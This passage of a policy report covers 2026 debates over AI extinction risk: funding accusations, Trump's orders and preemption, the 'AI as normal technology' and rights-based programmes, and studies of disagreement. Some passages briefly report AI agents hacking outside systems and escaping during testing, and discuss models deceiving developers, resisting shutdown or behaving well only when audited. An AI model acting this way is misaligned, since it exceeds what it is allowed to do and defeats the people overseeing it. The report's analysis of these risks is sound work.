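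Both sides also pay for online content. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make AI safety content, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. On the other side, Obsolete describes a *WIRED* investigation by Taylor Lorenz, who found marketing agencies offering influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that Chinese AI is a threat.

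### The charge in reverse

Each side now accuses the other of running a paid campaign. Much of the argument is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of AI safety work. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a Stanford student paper, Wang (2026) claims that a network of the movement's donors, researchers and political groups planned a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Coxon was part of something similar. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who chose his moment with a network's support, but accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

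Some of the figures in this campaign are misleading. The *New York Post* used a report by the Bull Moose Project to claim that a network of "doomer" donors had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive. Coefficient Giving, the organisation at the centre of that network, has spent much of its money on other causes, such as global health. The Bull Moose report's figure of $611 million for donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations is much more relevant, and still a great deal of money.

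Johnston has the most detailed evidence for the opposite charge, that industry money is behind the backlash against safety advocates. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people or groups with ties to the White House, Leading the Future, or Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. The White House also shared a Pentagon post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reverse the usual complaint by calling these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

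Johnston shows convincingly that people with money at stake helped to spread the attacks, but his evidence that they coordinated them is weaker. He looked for accounts that were promoting the backlash, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all critics have industry ties. Any post that spread as widely as Coxon's would probably draw a sudden rise in criticism, even without coordination. Johnston acknowledges that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups are well funded too. Wang's charge has the same difficulty, because allies who share donors and opinions will often say similar things at the same time even without a plan.

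### What a motive can settle

Even if every accusation of a financial motive were true, that would not show whether AI is dangerous. A fire-alarm salesman has a financial motive to warn people about house fires, but the risk of fire is still real.

A motive does change how much weight someone's word deserves, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Say you think there is a 5 percent chance that some danger is real. An honest expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. If the expert warns you, the probability rises to

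(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 percent.

Then you learn that the expert was paid and would have warned you in either case. The warning is now evidence of neither danger nor safety, so your estimate should return to 5 percent, not fall to zero. The same is true of paid reassurance. If Leading the Future's donors would call AI safe whatever the facts were, their saying so should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

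By this reasoning, testimony that goes against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight. Coxon, for example, resigned two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic. Arguments based on evidence that outsiders can check, such as METR's measurements or the logs of an agent that escaped, don't depend on anyone's motives.

Motives matter much more in judging a policy than in judging whether a danger is real, because an interested party can be right about the danger and still propose a remedy that benefits itself. Outsiders often find it hard to judge the details that decide who gains, such as where a threshold lies, who appoints the inspectors, what a licence costs, or when a pause ends. OpenAI is an example. Its chief executive signed the statement on extinction, and its president helps to fund a campaign for light regulation and a federal law that would override stricter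 state laws. The president's funding does not cast doubt on the statement, but the chief executive's signature is no reason to trust the company's advice on federal law.

The most useful question about a company's proposal is therefore whether the company would accept a version that puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic supported state laws that apply to Anthropic, which counts in its favour, although a company of its size can easily afford to comply with them. A voluntary promise requires much more trust in a company than a rule that the company sponsors but cannot revoke, that outsiders enforce and that binds the largest developers most tightly.

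## What those who dismiss the risk propose instead

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covers, for example, software that unfairly rejects job applicants. People who don't want extinction to shape AI policy disagree sharply about laws like this. The Trump administration sees Colorado's law as a threat to American leadership in AI. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, wants governments to concentrate on the kind of harm the law addresses. Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, want AI to be widely available and society to be better at absorbing the harm it does.

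### Minimal regulation

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He then told officials to remove other barriers to the industry. According to ABC News, he did not issue a fuller order of his own on oversight until June 2026.

In the meantime he turned to the states. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of 11 December, gives three objections to state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Some laws push "ideological bias" into models, and some regulate business outside the state's borders. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on courts, money and federal agencies:

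- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, and states that have them lose part of their federal broadband funding. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state ones.
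- The Federal Trade Commission explains when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.

The order also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how states buy and use AI.

The complaint about start-ups fits some laws much better than others. Colorado's law covers ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, so a small company could struggle to comply with several versions of it, but California's safety law exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. The complaint about bias also fits some cases better than others. A state could in theory force a model to give a false answer to a factual question, but a ranking of job applicants is a prediction about people, and there is often no true ranking for a law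 to distort.

The administration's larger reasons are growth and competition with China. If lighter rules added 1 percent to American GDP, the gain would be about $310 billion a year, which is a serious argument against any rule that achieves little. The argument about China is weaker because China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment. This shows that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive, though China's rules are largely about political content and so don't show that strict safety rules wouldn't hurt growth.

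### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 went further than the orders. In the six posts, reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that AI suits Trump's instincts unusually well because it offers a race that America is winning, huge construction projects, a booming stock market and experts who tell him no.

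Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As evidence, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. Minimal regulation of this kind still lets the government act against companies, with few written rules limiting what the president may do to them. A company therefore can't check before building a model whether the president will object to it, as it could with a statute.

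His tone then softened, and on 29 September he published the voluntary accord with six companies. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that this is Trump's preferred name for AI.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China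 (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" need careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

These remarks are compatible if a guardrail is something a company accepts voluntarily. In two months Trump went from denying that there was anything to guard against to accepting that there was something. His policy has changed much less, since nothing he announced that autumn obliges a company to do anything.

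### Preemption in Congress

Preemption, the use of federal law or policy to override state laws, is the part of this programme that depends most on Congress. By late November 2026, Congress had rejected or failed to finish every version.

| When | Proposal | What Washington would offer in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Almost nothing | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
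| November 2025 | Stop states enforcing AI laws | Little | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
| Early June 2026 | Bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks | House draft |
| June 2026 | Block state AI laws | Federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age checks | White House offer to Congress |
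| September 2026 | Override state AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models | Senate draft |

Supporters of preempting state AI laws have had to offer more in return. When Republicans tried again in late 2025, they were still asking states to give up their laws for very little (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By June 2026, the White House was offering online safety laws in exchange, which annoyed free speech groups (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). A Senate draft reported that September would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power no state has claimed (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A president who wants preemption in order to reduce regulation may therefore find that Congress will only pass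 a version that increases it.

Which state laws a federal ban would block depends heavily on its wording, as the House draft shows. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the main terms of the draft, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote. Its ban on state laws about developing models would probably block California's safety law but might well spare Colorado's law, which is about using them. That nearly reverses the complaint in Trump's order, which singles out Colorado. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

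Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, which makes it harder for anyone who wants preemption to avoid a deal. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that the party's senators are debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Senator John Hickenlooper has asked the candidates for majority leader to have a plan ready on the first day. In a letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he suggests outside evaluation of models, a special Senate committee on AI, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*, 2026).

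Hickenlooper thinks Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67, plus two thirds of the House. A strict federal law before 2029 therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of at least 11 Republican senators, and a law preempting state AI rules needs Democratic votes. Unless one side gives way, the states will keep making most of America's AI law.

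### Preemption in the courts

The administration has also backed companies that challenge state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities, meaning the harm each side would suffer, favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

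Courts weigh harms in this way when they decide whether to suspend a law while a case continues, so xAI could still win. The ruling is also weak evidence of how courts would treat safety laws, since few judges would put a company's interests above those of people in fake sexual images. A challenge to California's law would be a better test. There, a 2023 Supreme Court decision would be an obstacle to the argument that such laws regulate beyond state borders. The Court upheld California's rules on how pigs must be housed if their pork is sold in the state, although nearly all the farmers were elsewhere, and refused to strike down a law merely because it affects business in other states.

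### If the administration is wrong

If AI does turn out to threaten a catastrophe, the administration could act quickly, provided it could see the danger. It has already banned one model temporarily, and presidents have broad emergency powers. But it would start without a permanent regulator or a routine right to inspect what companies do during training, so it would have to improvise, much as governments did when Covid spread in early 2020.

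Whether it would see the danger in time is more doubtful. Its main instrument is the order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under that order, officials run classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The companies' voluntary promise of up to 30 days' early access also comes from this order. The administration had sought 90 days in an earlier draft but dropped it after the industry complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order rules out any compulsory licence.

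These tests can help detect one danger, but they aren't designed to show whether a model would deceive its developers or resist correction. The results are secret, so outside scientists can't check them. If the federal government preempted state laws on incident reporting without replacing them, it would know less about AI failures than it does now. Trump has also never described any evidence that would change his mind, and officials who call the danger a hoax have little reason to look for it.

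### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people will be able to control AI and that its effects will spread over decades. A normal technology in their sense can still change the world, as electricity and the internet did.

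Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that discussions of AI often run together. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. The later steps are slower than invention. American factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, since hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be careful.

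They also think danger comes from power more than from intelligence. A brilliant system that can't spend money, change software or give orders can't do much damage. People can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what AI is allowed to do, with methods engineers already use for other machines, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs.

### Why restricting AI might backfire

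Many people who fear catastrophe want only a few carefully watched organisations to have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to nuclear non-proliferation and argue that it would make society more fragile. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Restrictions would have to become harsher every year to have the same effect.
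2. While restrictions lasted, most products would depend on a handful of models, so a flaw in one model would be a flaw in thousands of products. In the early 2000s, computer worms spread so widely partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows.
3. Only researchers inside those few companies could study the models closely, which would slow down work on safety.
4. If someone stole or copied a model anyway, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

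Each company with a restricted model is thus a single point of failure, because one theft would defeat the whole policy. Suppose three companies hold the only dangerous models and each has a 5 percent chance of having one stolen in any year. The chance that all three keep their models safe for ten years is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so a government's policy of relying on secrecy alone would probably fail within the decade.

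This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a weaker one against having them at all, because a delay of several years could give defenders time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences close to the place where harm happens. A model that writes a polite email can't know whether the recipient is a colleague or the target of a fraud, but an email provider can see that the same sender has written to a million people. Their essay divides the measures they favour into four groups:

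- Some protect society in general, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets.
- Others help governments understand AI. These include technical staff, research funding, cooperation between countries and rules that make developers disclose more.
- A further group would be useful whatever AI turns into. It includes early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.
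- The most contentious measures suit a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They include competition between developers, models that anyone can download, and several regulators in place of one.

Trump's June order contains a good example of resilience. It sets up a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Repaired software makes a hospital safer both from a criminal using a stolen model and from an AI agent acting on its own. But the administration disagrees with the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor about who should make the rules. It wants a single national standard, while they want many regulators,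 partly so that one regulator's mistake doesn't affect everyone.

### A single irreversible disaster

Critics conclude that a policy of resilience fails in the case that worries them most, human extinction, because resilience means recovering from harm and no one would be left to recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden disaster is unlikely because people give machines important responsibilities gradually. A company would not let an AI run a power grid until it had worked reliably in less dangerous jobs, so a system with bad goals or poor judgement should fail somewhere harmless first. They also argue that restriction is not the safe choice, because it creates the weaknesses described above. They advise governments to pursue the most contentious measures cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

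The criticism is also partly about a word. Recovery is useless after extinction, but much of what they call resilience works earlier, by making an attack or an accident less likely to succeed. A little arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Let N be the number of groups each year that try to cause a catastrophe with AI, or that might do so by accident, and let q be the chance that any one of them gets past society's defences. If q is very small, the yearly risk is about

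N × q

If there are 1,000 such groups (N) and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year (q), the risk is about 1 percent a year. Restriction lowers N and hardening lowers q. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restriction also raises q, because it keeps good tools and knowledge away from defenders. If restriction cut the number of groups to 100 but made each one five times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk would fall to 0.5 percent. If it made each one twenty times as likely, the risk would rise to 2 percent. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so both sides are guessing.

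For loss of control, the sum is less favourable to those who dismiss the risk. N is then the number of developers who train a system capable of taking over, and spreading the technology would clearly increase that number. Defences built by people and weaker AI also seem unlikely to hold against a much more capable system.

The incidents of 2026 are a problem for the argument that AI will be given responsibility gradually. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems and an Australian government portal before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them, and slow adoption by careful customers doesn't protect against that. But the failures were visible, and people could still stop the agents. The essay recommends better containment and tighter limits on access, which would probably have prevented at least some of the incidents.

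### Whether resilience can correct itself

If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the risk, much of their programme would still help. Incident reports, government expertise and repaired software would be useful against a superintelligence too, at least for a while. But the release of a downloadable model can't be undone. A government could respond to new evidence by banning further releases, but developers couldn't take back the models that thousands of people had already copied. Someone unsure about the risk should therefore be much more willing to adopt most of the programme than to encourage the release of the most capable models.

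This programme has the best means of detecting its own mistakes. The essay treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and recommends that governments fund research on how people use AI and how it fails. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They accepted that if AI able to do nearly everything people do arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of self-improvement inside a company. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they wrote with several colleagues, tested, among other things, whether agents behave consistently when they repeat a task. It found that agents had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

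That finding supports their forecast about adoption, because a business is unlikely to trust its accounts to an agent that does a task correctly one day and fails at it the next. It is less reassuring about safety, because developers use their own agents long before cautious customers do, and an unreliable agent with a lot of access is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. The asteroid network has its 1 percent threshold, but Narayanan and Kapoor have not said which observation should make a government stop treating AI as a normal technology.

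### Regulating present harms

The word "dismissal" fits AlgorithmWatch least well. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to making artificial general intelligence the main subject of policy.

Loi and colleagues object that talking about superintelligence as if it were bound to arrive treats a choice as if it were already settled. They argue that governments then ask only how to make superintelligence safe, and not which AI systems people want, who should build them and under what limits. This is a fair criticism of company leaders who treat the technology as inevitable. It doesn't apply to people who want to prohibit superintelligence, since they also think humanity can choose not to build it.

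They also object to longtermist calculations in which future generations outweigh any present concern, including basic rights. The break-even calculation leaves future generations out, but their objection about rights still applies to it. On a rights-based view of ethics, a government may not accept discrimination against some people because the total benefit to others is larger, and the formula has no term for dignity. But that view doesn't obviously favour ignoring extinction, since a company that exposes billions of people to even a small chance of death without asking them arguably violates their rights as well.

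Finally, they describe how human rights violations could also lead to disaster. Violations could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy could lose the ability to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate would fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they admit that their suspicion of a bias against such long causal chains needs more research. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to support the laws they propose.

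### The laws they want

AlgorithmWatch and its allies start from cases where automated systems have already hurt people. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits, relying partly on a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

One proposed remedy is the fundamental rights impact assessment, for which AlgorithmWatch develops tools. Before an organisation uses a risky system, it has to write down what the system is for, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and how people can complain. The EU's AI Act requires this of public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that use AI to decide who gets credit. If Dutch officials had been required to explain in advance why nationality belonged in a fraud score, they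 might have removed it. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

Such laws can also fail through weak enforcement. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered, so researchers can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is breaking the law.

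Campaigners want people rather than algorithms to decide whether someone loses their job. An EU directive on platform work, which covers drivers and couriers who find work through apps, forbids companies from letting an algorithm decide to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. AlgorithmWatch also investigates the working conditions of people who label data and train AI systems.

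Those who dismiss the risk often want AI surveillance banned outright. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has forbidden employers and schools to use AI that reads emotions, with a few exceptions, and has forbidden anyone to build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It still lets police use live facial recognition in public places for certain serious crimes, though AlgorithmWatch and many other groups wanted a complete ban.

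The demands about corporate power are the most ambitious. In 2023 three American groups, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, published a plan called *Zero Trust AI Governance*. It would require companies to prove that their systems are not harmful, and would bar the dominant cloud computing companies from owning large commercial AI services. Van Hollen's plan goes a little way in this direction. He wants the Senate to consider the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would limit how the largest platforms favour their own products.

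These proposals are hard to reconcile with the other two programmes. The White House wants to preempt laws on algorithmic discrimination, and the resilience programme depends on spreading AI to more users, including employers and police forces. The burden of proof in the *Zero Trust* plan is closer to Amodei's scheme for approving models before release than to anything in Trump's orders, although the plan's supporters are concerned about many more harms than Amodei is.

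### What rights laws would miss

If extinction turned out to be a real danger, countries with strong laws on present harms would already have some useful institutions. Their regulators would know how to demand documents, question engineers and take a system out of use. Firms would be used to proving their claims to outsiders. Limits on corporate power could also help, since a less powerful company would find it harder to resist a government order to stop.

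But most of these laws apply when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about people, so, like other rules on particular uses, they would not cover an agent that escapes during testing. Loi and colleagues want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future" but don't say what they are.

The programme is also poor at finding harms it doesn't look for. An auditor who compares rejection rates for men and women will find discrimination, but would not notice a model that behaves well only during the audit. AlgorithmWatch could add checks for this without giving up its principles, and says it is open to forecasting and other quantitative methods as long as rights and justice aren't overlooked. In Europe, other parts of the AI Act require developers to examine the risk of loss of control, but an American state that copied only the provisions on discrimination would lack that requirement.

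## Where the two sides agree and where they do not

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, and Amodei thinks the risk is serious, yet all three want developers to report incidents. A person's view of extinction risk is therefore a poor guide to the policies they support. Two studies have tried to find out why people disagree about the risk itself. In one, people with opposing views argued with each other for eight weeks. In the other, researchers used language models to analyze what podcast guests had said.

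### Eight weeks of argument

AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project with 22 people in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

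All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a world in which billions of people live under the control of machines. One worried participant lowered their forecast after moving some of the probability from a catastrophe to an AI takeover.

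The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics, median | Worried group, median |
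|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to the political reaction to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

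Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't explain it either, since the groups still disagreed widely about how likely a disaster would be that spared 40 percent of people.

Scientists who have worked with their opponents on other questions report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Those scientists could often run a study together and look at the result, but nobody can yet observe what happens in 2100.

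### Questions that might change minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250. For the most promising questions, each person estimated how likely the event in question was and what the long-term risk would be if it happened.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even this would settle little between one typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael at 22.9 percent. If METR found those abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's would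 hardly change, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent. Since they thought "no" was the more likely answer, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the gap of 22.7 points to shrink by only about one point.

Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. One sceptic explained that if those researchers weren't convincing now, their later opinions shouldn't count for much.

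The participants even disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for AI risk. The organisers asked about the economy growing by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070, which the worried group thought fairly likely and the sceptics very unlikely. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would signal higher risk, eight thought it would signal lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some reasoned that AI this useful must be powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that it must be controllable.

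Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but the events of 2026 bear on several of them.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Worried group | Sceptics | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Yes, with the Navier–Stokes problem |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for example by hacking | 30% | 5% | Agents have hacked outsiders; whether OpenAI's response counts is debatable |
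| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Apparently not yet |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | No, testing is voluntary |
| States enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | No |

The one clear answer so far, that AI solved such a problem in 2026, does almost nothing to settle the disagreement. Both groups had thought this unlikely to happen by 2030, but the sceptics had said that it would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group would have become slightly less worried.

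The METR question matters more. METR judged in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, which suggests it had not seen all three abilities together. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 percent.

The answers available in 2030 may still not show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, because participants' short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risks.

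### Agreement over a longer period

The groups were much closer on what AI will be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median worried participant 88 percent, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. They were also fairly close on whether AI would do great harm in the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, of at least one outcome such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being.

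The two groups disagreed about timing. The worried group put nearly all of its 40 percent before 2100, while the sceptics put 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent after that. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. These dates are hard to interpret. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether the question covers a world in which people choose to follow AI advisers that really represent their interests.

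The sceptics thought that even very capable AI would leave many important tasks to people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems. They reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

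Many of the sceptics still took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance that AI kills most of humanity is 1 percent or 25 percent. Their views on policy are far from Trump's, although their forecasts of extinction put them on the same side of the argument. If they are right about the timing, governments have decades to build institutions, which is a reason to start with modest ones but not to do nothing.

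The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how opinion divides among politicians or the public.

### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied many more people by collecting what guests said about the risks and effects of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions with the source and produced a final one. The models also added unstated premises that the argument needed.

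Each premise is a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

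| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

The guests often discussed present facts but seldom disagreed about them. Most of their disagreements were about how AI works and what it will do. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would mean writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, and he adds that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

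Across all the guests, the pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals that don't include people. The optimists usually answered that no credible path to superintelligence is in sight, or that because people design AI, it lacks the drives of an evolved creature.

In the argument over AI companions, by contrast, Koçak and colleagues found that a third of the disagreements were about values, because people who accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness may still deny that it offers a real relationship.

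The method has obvious weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that a language model had to infer, although two human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Podcast guests also don't represent any wider group. But the main result agrees with that of the forecasting project, which used completely different methods. Together, the two results make it hard to believe that people who dismiss the risk of extinction simply care less about extinction.

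Neither study was mainly about what governments should do. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much freedom to give up to make it slightly less likely, so values probably matter more in the policy disagreement than either study suggests.

### Who has to prove their case

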